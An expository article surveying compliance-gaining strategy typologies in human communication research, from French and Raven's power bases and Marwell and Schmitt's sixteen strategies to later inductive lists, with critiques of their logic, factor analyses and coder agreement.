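# Compliance-gaining strategy typologies: the lists, their critics, and AI manipulation lists

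## What is compliance gaining, and what makes a good list of strategies?

Compliance gaining is the attempt to get another person, called the target, to do something they might not otherwise have done. Examples include a parent trying to make a teenager study and a nurse trying to get a patient to finish a course of tablets. Social psychologists began the research, and many communication scholars took it up after 1967, when the sociologists Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt published a list of sixteen strategies. A strategy here means a category of message for gaining compliance, such as promise or threat. A typology is a list of strategies intended to classify such messages.

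Compliance gaining differs from persuasion in what the speaker is trying to change. Guadagno, in *Social influence*, calls persuasion the cognitive component of social influence, a change in attitudes, opinions or beliefs, and compliance the behavioural component. A driver who enjoys speed may slow down on spotting a police car, in which case the police have gained compliance without changing the driver's attitude. A smoker, by contrast, may accept everything a doctor says about tobacco, come to dislike the habit, and still smoke. The two overlap because changing someone's mind is one way of changing what they do, so a typology of compliance-gaining messages has to include arguments as well as bribes and threats. The typologies deal with messages, so they leave out wordless ways of gaining compliance, such as parking a police car by the road.

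### Why sort messages at all

A father who wants his son to do his homework could say almost anything. Boster (1977), in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection*, put the number of messages open to a persuader in any given situation at "a virtual infinity", and concluded that a science of particular messages is next to impossible. No two fathers use quite the same words, so a researcher who records exact wording can't count how often a message recurs. Grouping messages into a small set of categories lets the researcher ask whether fathers promise more than they threaten, or whether people threaten strangers more readily than friends. But every such finding depends on the categories, and if the line between promise and threat is in the wrong place, the counts of both are wrong.

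### The schemes before 1967

Shorter schemes already existed. Most classified kinds of power, or the ways people give in to it, rather than messages. Later researchers interpreted these classifications as categories of messages.

The social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven named five bases of power in 1959. Reward power and coercive power come from control over things the target wants or fears. Legitimate power exists where the target accepts that the other person has a right to ask, as when a supervisor assigns work. Expert power comes from knowledge, and OpenStax's *How do power bases work in organizational life?* adds that it holds only within a narrow area. Referent power comes from the target liking someone or wanting to be like them.

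Kelman, another social psychologist, set out three processes in 1961 by which a person accepts influence. Looking back on his work in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) explains that each has its own source of power. In compliance, the person wants to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval, and the influencer's power comes from control over the means to the person's goals. In identification, the person wants to keep up a relationship that forms part of who they are, and the power comes from the influencer's attractiveness. In internalization, the person finds that the suggested behaviour fits their own values, and the power comes from the influencer's credibility. Kelman's "compliance" is therefore much narrower than compliance gaining. The driver at the speed trap is a pure case of Kelman's compliance, which lasts only while someone is watching.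 A driver who slows down because a trusted engineer has explained braking distances has internalized the advice in Kelman's terms, yet the engineer has gained compliance in the sense used here.

Kelman had experimental evidence that his three processes differ. In an experiment published in 1958, Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as powerful, one as attractive, one as credible, and a control speaker as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one after only a reminder of the speaker, and one with neither. As Kelman's model predicted, attitude change depended on surveillance for the powerful speaker, on the reminder for the attractive one, and on neither for the credible one. However, Kelman measured attitudes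 and varied the speaker's standing rather than the type of message, so the result supports three processes of influence but doesn't show that there are three kinds of message.

In Boster's reading, French and Raven split Kelman's power category into reward and coercion, renamed attractiveness as referent power, kept the expertise half of credibility, and added the fairly new category of legitimate power.

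The sociologist Amitai Etzioni wanted to compare organizations such as prisons, firms and churches. In *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations*, he distinguished three kinds of power: coercive power uses physical force or restraint, remunerative power uses wages and other material resources, and normative power uses symbols such as esteem, prestige and acceptance. Normative power includes both the prestige that superiors hand out and the acceptance that a group of equals gives or withholds. Etzioni considered making the second a separate category but decided against it, because he was classifying power by the means of control and both sorts use the same means.

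Talcott Parsons, also a sociologist, built his scheme by crossing two variables. Parsons, in *Sobre el Concepto de Influencia*, the Spanish translation of an article of 1963, asked first whether the speaker works on the target's situation or on the target's intentions, and then whether the consequences held out to the target are good or bad. Two variables with two values each give four types. A landlord who wants a lodger to turn the music down could use any of them:

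| | Good for the target | Bad for the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Works on the situation** | Inducement: "Turn it down and I'll take ten pounds off the rent." | Deterrence: "Turn it down or I'll end the lease." |
| **Works on intentions** | Persuasion: "You'll sleep better before your exam." | Activation of commitments: "You promised quiet after ten." |

In the table, "persuasion" is Parsons's term for one way of getting results. It is narrower than persuasion in the sense of changing attitudes.

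These schemes classify the same acts differently. One employer might offer a bonus for punctuality, while another docks the pay of latecomers. French and Raven would put these in separate categories, reward and coercion. Parsons would also separate them; he remarked that Kelman had not distinguished economic inducement from the use of power. Etzioni would class both as remunerative power, since both work through wages, but he would separate docking a man's pay from locking him up.

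### Four tests of a classification

Logicians used to teach the sorting of things into kinds as its own subject, called logical division, which was central to logic until about 1920. Frické's *Logical division* describes it as dividing a class into the subclasses that make it up. Three of the tests below come from that tradition. The fourth, agreement between coders, comes from the practical work of getting people to apply a list.

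**The categories should follow one principle of division**, meaning that they differ from one another in a single respect. Shirts sorted into short-sleeved and long-sleeved differ in sleeve length, but adding a pile for blue shirts introduces colour as a second principle. Mixed principles do not always cause visible trouble. Sorting the drinks in a fridge into milk, juice and cans mixes contents with packaging, which works as long as the only canned drink is cola but fails once somebody buys canned juice. Etzioni held to one principle when he refused to split normative power, though a second was tempting. Parsons used two principles, which is legitimate because he crossed them openly so that every category has a value on both, as when shirts are sorted into a grid by sleeve length and colour.

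**Categories should be mutually exclusive**, so that no item belongs to more than one. In his logic textbook, Watts warned against dividing men into the rich, the poor, the learned and the tall, because a tall man can also be learned. Categories that follow from a single principle don't overlap, so logicians treated overlap as the best sign that a list mixed principles. Boster found such an overlap in the 1967 list. A father who says "Your friends would be proud of you if you did well in math" is appealing to other people's good opinion and also pointing to a good consequence of studying, and the list has a separate strategy for each.

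Before coders can use this test to say that a message fits two categories, they have to agree on what counts as one message. A letter, for example, may contain a promise in its first line and a threat in its last. Similarly, Etzioni observed that most organizations use all three of his kinds of power. This isn't a flaw in his scheme, because an organization can do more than one thing, as a prison does when it both coerces its inmates and pays them for work.

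Categories can also overlap when the distinction between them seems clear, as with reward and punishment. The political scientist Baldwin pointed out in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* that a $100 bonus is no reward to a man who expected $200. Similarly, "No bonus for you tomorrow unless you work hard today" is a threat the day before a firm hands out its Christmas bonuses, but not the day after. To preserve the distinction, Baldwin proposed establishing what the target expected when the attempt began, then calling anything better a reward and anything worse a punishment. He conceded that finding out what the target expected is difficult in practice. A coder who has only the text of a message will often be unable to do it.

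**A good list is exhaustive**, meaning that every item of the kind in question belongs somewhere on it. Adding an "other" category doesn't solve the problem if many items end up there. The list of five bases of power had a similar problem. Northern Arizona University's *Mechanisms of Social Control*, which calls the scheme "our original statement" and so seems to come from one of its originators, has a sixth base, informational power, and divides legitimate power into four varieties. It also counts approval from someone we like as a form of reward, where such cases had been wrongly placed under referent power. Even then, it claims only that the six bases cover most social influence. Parsons's grid is less exposed to this problem because two variables with two values each produce exactly four cells, though he allowed for limiting cases in which the target has no choice at all, such as an outright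 gift or sheer compulsion.

A good list should also produce **agreement between coders**, meaning that different people who apply it to the same items get the same answers. Suppose two people sort mugs into large and small. The classification passes the first three tests because it uses a single principle, size, and every mug is either large or small but not both. It fails this test because the two people will disagree about the medium-sized mugs unless they have a rule for where large begins.

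An encyclopedia article from ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, notes that only some theories of classification require a single criterion, exclusive classes and exhaustive classes. A supermarket with aisles for frozen, organic and baby food uses several criteria, and its categories overlap, but shoppers can still find what they need. These rules matter more for a typology of strategies, because researchers use it to count how often each strategy appears. If a message fits under two headings, the totals for both depend on the coder's habits. If a common kind of message has no heading, it will look as though nobody uses it.

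### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two coders match. It flatters short lists. Two coders who assigned messages by rolling dice would still match now and then, and the fewer the categories, the more often they would do so. Cohen's kappa, which bears the name of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, removes the matches that luck would supply:

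kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 messages into five categories, and each coder uses every category equally often. The probability that both pick a given category by chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so across all five categories the probability of chance agreement is 0.20. If the coders match on 60 messages, kappa is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.5. They made 40 more matches than the 20 expected by chance, which is half of the 80 additional matches possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the coders matched less often than expected by chance.

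The same 60% agreement gives a different kappa depending on the number of categories. With two equally used categories, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.2, while with sixteen, chance agreement is about 6% and kappa is 0.57. Kappa also depends on how evenly the coders use the categories. If both coders put 90% of messages into one of two categories, they would agree on 82% by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

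Kappa is a single figure for the whole list, so it does not show which categories the coders confused. A high value also does not prove that the categories are sound, because two coders who have learned the rule "when in doubt, call it a promise" will agree well even on a list full of overlaps.

### Where lists come from and how researchers use them

Researchers derive deductive lists from theory and earlier writing, and inductive lists from messages people have produced.

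Researchers can study the use of either kind of list in two ways. In a selection procedure, people read ready-made messages and rate how likely they would be to use each one. In a construction procedure, people write their own messages, which researchers then code. Coder agreement is a visible problem in the construction procedure because someone has to assign each message to a strategy. In a selection procedure, the researcher has already written each message to fit a strategy, so a bad fit goes unnoticed until someone checks for it, as Boster did with the example of the father and the maths homework.

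## How was the 1967 list of sixteen strategies made and tested?

The list began as part of a general model of compliance gaining, which Marwell and Schmitt proposed in *Compliance-Gaining Behavior* (1967). The model emphasized the variables that lead one person to use techniques another person avoids. Describing those differences required names for the techniques, so they drew up a "preliminary list" of strategies to cover the wide range of things people do to gain compliance. They illustrated the model with a problem from sociology, the relationship between social class and the schoolchildren whom adults define as "behavior problems". A researcher would need to distinguish the techniques to test whether children from different classes handle their teachers differently.

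The paper, subtitled *A Synthesis and Model*, presents a deductive list. Some of its strategies clearly resemble categories in earlier schemes. Promise and threat correspond to French and Raven's reward power and coercive power, and to Parsons's inducement and deterrence. Moral appeal looks like a case of Parsons's activation of commitments. But the new list makes finer distinctions than any earlier scheme. For example, none of the earlier schemes had a separate category for giving someone a present before making a request.

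Marwell and Schmitt defined the sixteen strategies in a second 1967 paper, *Dimensions of Compliance-Gaining Behavior*, and reported a survey in which students said which ones they would use.

### The sixteen strategies

In one of Marwell and Schmitt's cases, a father wants his teenage son, Dick, to study more. The examples in the table use that case.

| Strategy | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
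| **Promise** | The speaker will reward the target for complying. | Dick will get a bigger allowance if he studies more. |
| **Threat** | The speaker will punish the target for not complying. | Dick will lose the use of the car if he doesn't start studying more. |
| **Positive expertise** | Complying will bring a reward through "the nature of things". | Good grades will get Dick into college and then into a good job. |
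| **Negative expertise** | Not complying will bring a penalty through "the nature of things". | With poor grades Dick won't get into college or find a good job. |
| **Liking** | The speaker is friendly and helpful, to put the target in a good frame of mind. | The father is as pleasant as he can be before he brings up studying. |
| **Pre-giving** | The speaker rewards the target before asking. | The father raises Dick's allowance, then says he now expects him to study. |
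| **Aversive stimulation** | The speaker keeps punishing the target until the target complies. | Dick can't use the car until he studies more. |
| **Debt** | The target owes the speaker compliance for past favours. | The father has saved for Dick's education, so Dick owes him good grades. |
| **Moral appeal** | Not complying is immoral. | It is wrong for anyone not to get the best grades they can. |
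| **Positive self-feeling** | The target will feel better about himself if he complies. | Dick will be proud of himself if he studies more. |
| **Negative self-feeling** | The target will feel worse about himself if he doesn't comply. | Dick will be ashamed of himself if he gets bad grades. |
| **Positive altercasting** | A person with good qualities would comply. | Dick is mature and intelligent, so he will naturally want to study. |
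| **Negative altercasting** | Only a person with bad qualities would not comply. | Only someone very childish refuses to study. |
| **Altruism** | The speaker badly needs the target to comply. | The father very much wants Dick to get into a good college and asks him to study as a personal favour. |
| **Positive esteem** | People the target values will think better of him if he complies. | The whole family will be very proud of Dick if he gets good grades. |
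| **Negative esteem** | People the target values will think worse of him if he doesn't comply. | The whole family will be very disappointed if Dick's grades are poor. |

"Altercasting" means casting the other person (in Latin, *alter*) in a role, such as the mature young man, and relying on him to play it. The name "expertise" is misleading, because the father needs no special knowledge to say that good grades lead to good jobs. Positive expertise differs from promise in who supplies the reward. In a promise, the father pays the allowance himself. In positive expertise, the college place and the job come from a college and an employer.

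Boster noted that Marwell and Schmitt gave no detailed logical analysis of their categories, so readers have to work out from the definitions how the strategies differ. Some of the differences are small. Threat and aversive stimulation can both involve taking away the car, and they differ only in timing. A father who uses threat will take the car away if Dick keeps neglecting his books, while a father who uses aversive stimulation has already taken it and will give it back when Dick starts to study. Promise and pre-giving also differ in timing, since a promised increase in allowance comes after Dick studies, while pre-giving provides it before his father asks him to.

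Ten of the sixteen strategies form five pairs, each with a positive version that points to something good and a negative version that points to something bad. Promise and threat are one pair, and the others are the positive and negative versions of expertise, self-feeling, altercasting and esteem. The remaining six strategies are unpaired. Moral appeal, for example, appears only as a reproach, although a father could also tell his son that studying is the right thing to do.

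The list adapts well to new settings. By 1977 researchers had used it to write three more questionnaires, covering eleven situations that Marwell and Schmitt had not used, and Boster reports that they always found a suitable message for every strategy. This is good evidence that the strategies aren't specific to fathers and homework. It doesn't establish that the list is exhaustive, though, because the researchers wrote the messages to fit the strategies. To test exhaustiveness, they would have had to collect messages people actually send and look for a strategy that fits each one.

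### The survey

Marwell and Schmitt gave 608 undergraduates a questionnaire describing four hypothetical situations, each with sixteen ready-made messages, one for every strategy. In this selection procedure, each student rated all 64 messages on a six-point scale from "definitely would use" to "definitely would not use".

The ratings therefore measure stated willingness to use a message. The survey had no targets, so the ratings can't show whether a message would work. A student could favor the speech about college and a good job even if Dick had heard it too often for it to affect him, or reject the threat about the car even if it were the only message that would get him to study. Marwell and Schmitt also didn't observe anyone trying to gain compliance. Undergraduates rating the father's messages had to imagine being a parent, though they may have been in Dick's position only a year or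 two before.

Boster, who obtained the original data from Marwell, gives the average rating for each strategy across the four situations. A rating of 1 means "definitely would use" and 6 means "definitely would not use", so lower numbers mean greater willingness. For the five pairs the averages were:

| Pair | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|
| Promise and threat | 4.10 | 5.14 |
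| Expertise | 2.40 | 3.35 |
| Self-feeling | 3.80 | 4.68 |
| Altercasting | 3.38 | 4.98 |
| Esteem | 3.99 | 4.95 |

In every pair the students preferred the positive version, usually by about a point. Among the unpaired strategies, they were most willing to use liking (2.91), followed by pre-giving (4.01), altruism (4.48), moral appeal (4.61), debt (4.77) and aversive stimulation (5.08). Only four of the sixteen averages fall on the "would use" side of the scale's midpoint: positive expertise, liking, negative expertise and positive altercasting. The students most readily accepted pointing out the natural consequences of an action, even when those consequences were bad.

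These averages are less precise than a sample of 608 students would suggest, because each rests on only four messages. Boster pointed out that the number of messages is the sample size that matters for a claim about a strategy. His example was threat, which can be anything from "I won't fix dinner tonight" to "I want a divorce". Four mild threats would make the strategy look far more acceptable than four severe ones, however many students rated them. The spread he found among messages of the same strategy implies that an average could easily be off by about 0.4 of a point. The averages for positive esteem, pre-giving and promise lie within 0.11 of one another, so their order is not meaningful.

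In 1977 Gerald Miller, Boster and two colleagues wrote new messages for the sixteen strategies, set in four new situations, and asked 168 people to rate them. Thirteen strategies held roughly their 1967 positions, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sets of averages. The exceptions were promise, altruism and threat. Threat rose from last place to seventh. Boster attributed the shifts to the wide variety of messages these three strategies allow. That seems the most likely explanation, though the two studies also used different people and scales.

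Marwell and Schmitt suggested that people would choose different strategies in different situations, but they hadn't designed the survey to test this. Boster went back to their four situations and noticed that in two of them the speaker could believe he was acting for the target's own good, as a father can when he tells his son to study. In the other two, only the speaker stood to gain. Students were readier to use the strategies when the target would benefit. The average rating across all sixteen strategies was about 3.9 in those situations and 4.4 in the others, with lower ratings meaning greater readiness. The difference was larger than variation among the messages would probably produce, but Boster had looked for a pattern after seeing the ratings and had only two situations of each kind, so the finding needed a fresh test.

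### From sixteen strategies to five factors

Marwell and Schmitt used factor analysis to find out whether the sixteen strategies could be reduced to a few broader kinds. According to *Compliance-Gaining Message-Selection*, researchers in this field usually group rated messages this way.

Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations among a larger set of ratings. Suppose a restaurant asks several hundred customers how likely they would be to order oysters, mussels, prawns, cheesecake, trifle and ice cream. Customers who rate oysters highly will tend to rate mussels and prawns highly too, and those who like cheesecake will tend to like trifle. Factor analysis would probably find two factors here. Each dish has a loading on each factor, a number calculated from the correlations that expresses how closely the dish's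 ratings follow the factor. A researcher who saw high loadings for the three shellfish on one factor and for the three desserts on the other would call the factors "shellfish" and "desserts". The researcher chooses these names and usually also has to judge how many factors are worth keeping.

In the 1967 survey, Marwell and Schmitt added up each student's four ratings for a strategy, one from each situation, which gave every student sixteen scores. They then correlated the scores for each of the 120 pairs of strategies. Adding the ratings together made each score steadier but hid differences between situations. A student who would threaten a son but never a stranger could end up with the same score for threat as one who was somewhat willing to threaten anyone.

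Marwell and Schmitt settled on five factors:

- rewarding activity
- punishing activity
- expertise
- activation of impersonal commitments
- activation of personal commitments

The last two names resemble Parsons's phrase. An impersonal commitment is the target's commitment to a general standard that anyone can invoke. For example, anybody could tell Dick that it is wrong to waste his abilities. A personal commitment is to a particular person, so only someone who has made sacrifices for Dick can ask for good grades in return.

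Marwell and Schmitt used an oblique solution, which allows the factors to correlate with one another. In the restaurant example, shellfish and desserts might correlate because hungrier customers rate everything more highly. When factors correlate, a researcher can run the same procedure on the factors to look for broader, second-order factors behind them. Marwell and Schmitt found two, which Boster describes as the positive messages and the negative messages.

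These factors can only reflect differences between students, because if all 608 had given identical ratings, there would have been no correlations to analyse. Yet according to Boster, Marwell and Schmitt also argued that individuals did not differ significantly in their compliance-gaining behaviour. They attributed most of the apparent differences to "halo", which usually means letting a general impression colour every rating, or to the way people use a rating scale, since some give high ratings whatever the question. Boster objected that they defined neither term and that the argument contradicted their own use of the factors. The argument also fits poorly with the first paper, in which their main interest was what makes individuals differ.

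When Boster added up each student's ratings across all the strategies, consistent differences between students accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in the totals. Some students could have been more willing to put pressure on people, or they could merely have used the "would use" end of the scale more freely, so the figure alone doesn't rule out Marwell and Schmitt's explanation. After a fuller reanalysis of the data, Boster replaced the five factors with a single dimension.

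### The comparison with French and Raven

Marwell and Schmitt tried to match their five factors to French and Raven's five bases of power. A close match would have supported both schemes, because the factors came from students' ratings and French and Raven had arrived at their bases by theory. Boster calls the attempt "highly qualified and diffident" and reports that even Marwell and Schmitt found the match very forced.

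Rewarding activity clearly corresponds to reward power, and punishing activity to coercive power. Expertise differs from expert power despite the similar name, because expert power depends on the target's belief that the speaker knows something, whereas the expertise strategies only point to what will happen in the ordinary course of events. The two kinds of commitment are harder still to place. Legitimate power rests on a right to ask, but a speaker can make a moral appeal without one. People can also feel indebted without the liking that underlies referent power. For example, a son who can't stand his father may still feel that he owes him something.

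Boster thought the comparison rested on the wrong kind of evidence. Factor analysis groups strategies that the same people are willing to use, even if the messages have little in common. If restaurant customers who ordered oysters also tended to order champagne, champagne would load on the same factor as shellfish, even though it isn't a kind of shellfish. Whether promise is a form of reward power is a question about definitions. Boster argued that researchers should answer it by checking whether every message that counts as a promise also meets French and Raven's rule for reward, and the ratings of 608 students have no bearing on that.

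## Which lists followed, and how do they differ?

Miller, Boster, Roloff and Seibold (1977) kept Marwell and Schmitt's sixteen strategies but changed the situations. Most later researchers made their own lists, usually by asking people how they get their way. The new lists have between four and twenty-two categories, and the same name can mean different things in different lists.

### Sixteen strategies in four new situations

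To test Marwell and Schmitt's suggestion that strategy choice depends on the situation, Miller and colleagues varied whether the speaker and the target were intimates or strangers, which they called interpersonal and noninterpersonal situations, and whether the consequences were long-term or short-term. Asking a partner to move to another city, for example, would be interpersonal and long-term, while haggling with a car dealer would be noninterpersonal and short-term. The questionnaire had one situation for each of the four combinations and sixteen ready-made messages for each situation. The 168 respondents were students at a Midwestern state university and a community college, plus some army recruiters on a college extension course, whose job involved gaining compliance.

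People's willingness to use a given strategy differed significantly between situations, but the direction and size of the difference depended on the strategy. The results supported neither of two predictions that Boster says one might have made, at least as a general rule. The first was that people might avoid threats and other negative strategies with intimates, because such messages could damage the relationship. The second was that they might avoid them with anyone they expected to keep dealing with, because the target would have time to retaliate.

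In his dissertation, completed the same year, Boster argued that the situations might not be responsible for these differences. He and his co-authors had written different messages for each situation, so the ratings couldn't separate the effect of the situation from the effect of the wording. For example, people might accept "I'll shop elsewhere" to a car dealer more readily than "I'll leave you" to a partner because the dealer is a stranger or because the threat is milder. When Boster reanalysed the data with this in mind, he found no sign that the situation mattered.

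Miller and colleagues also looked at which strategies went together in people's ratings. Because the groupings changed from one situation to another, the researchers concluded that a general typology was unlikely. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Like the 1967 factors, the groupings reflect people's willingness to use the strategies, which can change between situations even if people would recognize a promise as a promise in all of them. The differences in wording could also have affected the groupings.

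*Situational influences on the selection of compliance-gaining messages* (1985) reported two studies that used six dimensions of situations identified by Cody and McLaughlin in 1980, plus a seventh, to predict which messages people would choose. Respondents in the first study read hypothetical situations, as in most research of this kind, while those in the second recalled a real persuasion attempt they had taken part in. The situation had only a few small effects in both studies, which makes it harder to argue that each kind of situation needs its own typology.

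### Lists made from people's own accounts

In 1977 the psychologist Toni Falbo asked students to write about "How I get my way" and sorted their answers into sixteen strategies. Starting from what people wrote helped her avoid a problem with deriving strategies from earlier theories, which can easily miss something the theorists never considered. Marwell and Schmitt's 1967 list also has sixteen strategies, but the two lists have little else in common. Falbo's includes deceit, hinting, persistence and simply stating what one wants, none of which has a category in the earlier list. It also includes the *fait accompli*, in which people get their way by doing what they want without asking, and which needn't involve a message.

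Falbo used multidimensional scaling to study what distinguishes one strategy from another. This technique turns judgments of similarity into a map, on which strategies that people judge to be alike appear close together. The researcher then has to interpret the map's directions, and Falbo took one to run from direct to indirect strategies and the other from rational to nonrational ones.

Cody, McLaughlin and Jordan, in *A multidimensional scaling of three sets of compliance-gaining strategies* (1980), gave their respondents more of the work. People wrote down the strategies they would use in three situations and then sorted the strategies themselves. The researchers used multidimensional scaling and cluster analysis, which collects similar items into groups, to find four types:

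- direct-rational
- manipulation
- exchange
- threat

Someone who wants to borrow a friend's car might ask for it and explain why, flatter the friend first, offer to fill the tank, or threaten never to do the friend another favour. A fifth type, claims to expertise, emerged only in a situation that involved negotiation. Moral appeal and altercasting did not emerge as separate types, perhaps because few people wrote such messages or because the sorters saw them as versions of other types.

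Cody and colleagues wanted a list that researchers could use to study why people prefer one strategy to another, and they urged later studies to offer respondents more relevant choices. In 1979, the communication scholar Ruth Anne Clark had studied how strategy choice depends on the speaker's self-interest and on how much the speaker wants the target to like them. A tenant who is moving out tomorrow and wants her deposit back can be blunter than one who hopes to stay friends with the landlord. Some of the types from the sorting matched strategies Clark had used, and some matched those in a 1979 study by Fitzpatrick and Winke on interpersonal conflict. Cody and colleagues took this as independent support for parts of both schemes.

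### Lists for workplaces and classrooms

The psychologists David Kipnis, Stuart Schmidt and Ian Wilkinson wanted to know how people influence their bosses, co-workers and subordinates. For a study they published in 1980, they asked 165 managers to describe an occasion when they had got their way at work. They turned the answers into a questionnaire and asked a second, larger group of employees how often they used each tactic. A factor analysis of the replies produced eight dimensions:

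- assertiveness
- ingratiation
- rationality
- sanctions
- exchange
- upward appeal
- blocking
- coalitions

Upward appeal means taking the request to the target's superiors, and a coalition means getting colleagues to back it, so both tactics suit an office. The tactics came from people's own accounts, but the dimensions came from ratings, so Boster's objection to the 1967 factors applies to these dimensions too.

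*How Managers Influence Subordinates* reports another workplace study, with seventeen categories. The researchers collected 257 usable accounts through structured interviews with managers in public and private organizations. Unlike Marwell and Schmitt, they included failed attempts, and asked why each attempt succeeded or failed and what its long-term consequences were. The study covered only influence over subordinates, yet it has about twice as many categories as the list by Kipnis and his colleagues, which also covered bosses and co-workers. The number of categories seems to depend at least as much on how researchers group what people do as on how much it varies.

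The classroom lists came from a series of studies of teachers' power. In *Power in the classroom III* (1985), Kearney, Plax, Richmond and McCroskey wanted to identify the "behavior alteration techniques" that schoolteachers use to manage pupils. Students listed techniques and sample messages without a scenario, and the researchers derived eighteen techniques from these lists. Teachers who saw the eighteen reported using only seven frequently, mostly those involving rewards or the pupil's responsibility to other people.

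The classroom list soon grew to twenty-two strategies. Claus (2013), in *The Effects of Student Behavior Alteration Techniques on Student Motives to Communicate*, explains that the next study in the series also asked teachers to generate a list, which added deferred reward, punishment from others, peer modelling and teacher feedback. Many of the twenty-two have close counterparts in the 1967 list. For example, both lists classify "You owe me" as debt. But the classroom list also has strategies that depend on the school's authority, such as "Do it, I'm just telling you what I was told."

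The researchers hoped to explain how teachers' use of power affects learning. They and their colleagues divided the techniques into prosocial, antisocial and neutral. Students who reported that their teachers used more prosocial techniques also reported more affective learning, which concerns attitudes to a course rather than knowledge of it. Both measures came from the students themselves, so the correlation could mean that students who enjoy a course remember its teacher more kindly.

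Students' reactions also seem to depend on the teacher's manner. According to Claus, students said they would be least likely to resist a teacher who used prosocial techniques and had a warm manner, with plenty of smiling and eye contact. With a cold teacher, they reported more resistance to prosocial techniques than to antisocial ones. The researchers suggested that encouragement from a cold teacher sounds sarcastic or insincere. Students may take "You are good at it" as mockery from such a teacher, even though the phrase still belongs to the category of self-esteem.

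Other researchers turned the twenty-two techniques into a checklist to measure how teachers manage a class. Waltman noted in *An assessment of the convergent and discriminant validity of the BATs checklist* that the checklist was widely used, though little work had examined whether it measured what it was supposed to.

### Is an inductive list better?

Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin, in *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981), argued that an inductive list gives a more valid and reliable classification than a deductive one. They drew their own list of fourteen strategies from messages people had composed: ingratiation, promise, debt, esteem, allurement, aversive stimulation, threat, guilt, warning, altruism, direct request, explanation, hinting and deceit.

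The direct request category is the best argument for building a list from people's own messages. Asking is the most ordinary way to get someone to do something, yet Marwell and Schmitt's 1967 list has no category for a plain request, such as the father saying "Dick, please go and do your homework". Altruism comes closest, but it requires the father to ask for a personal favour. The 1967 list also lacks hinting, deceit and explanation. However, the new list has no separate category for moral appeal or altercasting, so it is not fuller in every respect.

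Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin also used multidimensional scaling to look for properties that distinguish the strategies in people's messages. If people see meaningful differences between hinting and explanation, that is a reason to list them separately. But it wouldn't justify preferring the new list to the old one, because people may see equally meaningful differences between Marwell and Schmitt's categories.

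Boster, James Stiff and Rodney Reynolds replied in 1985 with a paper on whether people respond differently to inductive and deductive lists. They found that people responded to the two in much the same way. A researcher who wants to measure how ready someone is to put pressure on others should therefore be able to use either list. But similar ratings don't show which list better covers the messages people send, so Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin could still be right that the 1967 list had gaps.

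Inductive lists have their own problem, because the results depend on what the researcher asks. If Cody and colleagues had left out the negotiation scenario, they would have had no category for claims to expertise. Kearney and her colleagues tried to avoid this by not giving students any scenarios, but they still had to decide which of the students' phrases belonged together. The resulting techniques strongly resemble the 1967 strategies. This may be because the students independently confirmed much of Marwell and Schmitt's list, or because the researchers, who knew the earlier work, saw its categories in what the students wrote.

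The techniques on a list also depend on the speaker's position. Claus describes a later study by Golish (1999), who suspected that students would use different techniques on their instructors because students have less power and more to lose. She asked 236 undergraduates to write messages for four scenarios, such as asking for an extension or disputing a grade. She dropped the fourth, a request to cancel the last exam, because students didn't find it believable. The remaining messages yielded nineteen techniques, including flattery, pleading and complaining, which have no counterparts in the list for teachers.

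### Four strategies across the lists

The table compares how seven of the lists cover threat, ingratiation, deceit and giving reasons. Ingratiation here means making oneself agreeable to the target to gain compliance.

| List | Threat | Ingratiation | Deceit | Giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marwell and Schmitt, 1967** | Threat; aversive stimulation is separate | Split into liking and pre-giving | Missing | No general category; expertise covers natural consequences |
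| **Falbo, 1977** | Threat | Divided: flattery goes under deceit, and putting the target in a good mood is separate | Deceit, merged with flattery | Reason; persuasion is separate |
| **Cody and colleagues, 1980** | Threat | No category of its own; manipulation is closest | No category of its own; manipulation is closest | Merged with directness as direct-rational |
| **Kipnis and colleagues, 1980** | Split between sanctions and blocking | Ingratiation | No category of its own | Renamed rationality |
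| **Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin, 1981** | Threat; warning and aversive stimulation are separate | Ingratiation, merging liking and pre-giving | Deceit | Explanation |
| **Kearney and colleagues, 22 techniques** | Split by the source of the punishment: the teacher, other people or the behaviour itself | Missing | Missing | No general category; reasons appear under several headings |
| **Golish, 1999** | Renamed punishing the teacher; verbal force is separate | Renamed flattery | Missing; general excuses are closest | Evidence of preparation/logic |

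Every list includes some form of threat, but they define it differently. In the classroom list, "Your friends will make fun of you" is punishment from others. Marwell and Schmitt would have called it negative esteem, because the punishment doesn't come from the persuader.

Deceit has its own category in only two of the seven lists, though people lie to get what they want. One difficulty is that deceit concerns whether a message is true, while most of the other categories concern what the speaker offers, asks or points out. A father who promises his son a bigger allowance but doesn't intend to pay it is both promising and deceiving, and a coder who reads only his words will record the promise. Similarly, Golish's list has an honesty-sincerity category, with the example of a student who says she was ill and didn't have time to study. Her message would go into that category even if she were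 lying.

Giving reasons is also hard to classify, because a promise or a warning gives the target a reason to comply too. Marwell and Schmitt sorted reasons by their content, while Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin gave explanation its own category. If a teacher tells a pupil, "You'll need maths for the job you want," this is positive expertise in the 1967 list and deferred reward in the classroom list. With Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin's list, a coder could choose explanation or allurement, their name for a reward that comes from someone or something other than the speaker. A researcher counting how often teachers give reasons would therefore get different totals from the same lessons, depending on the list.

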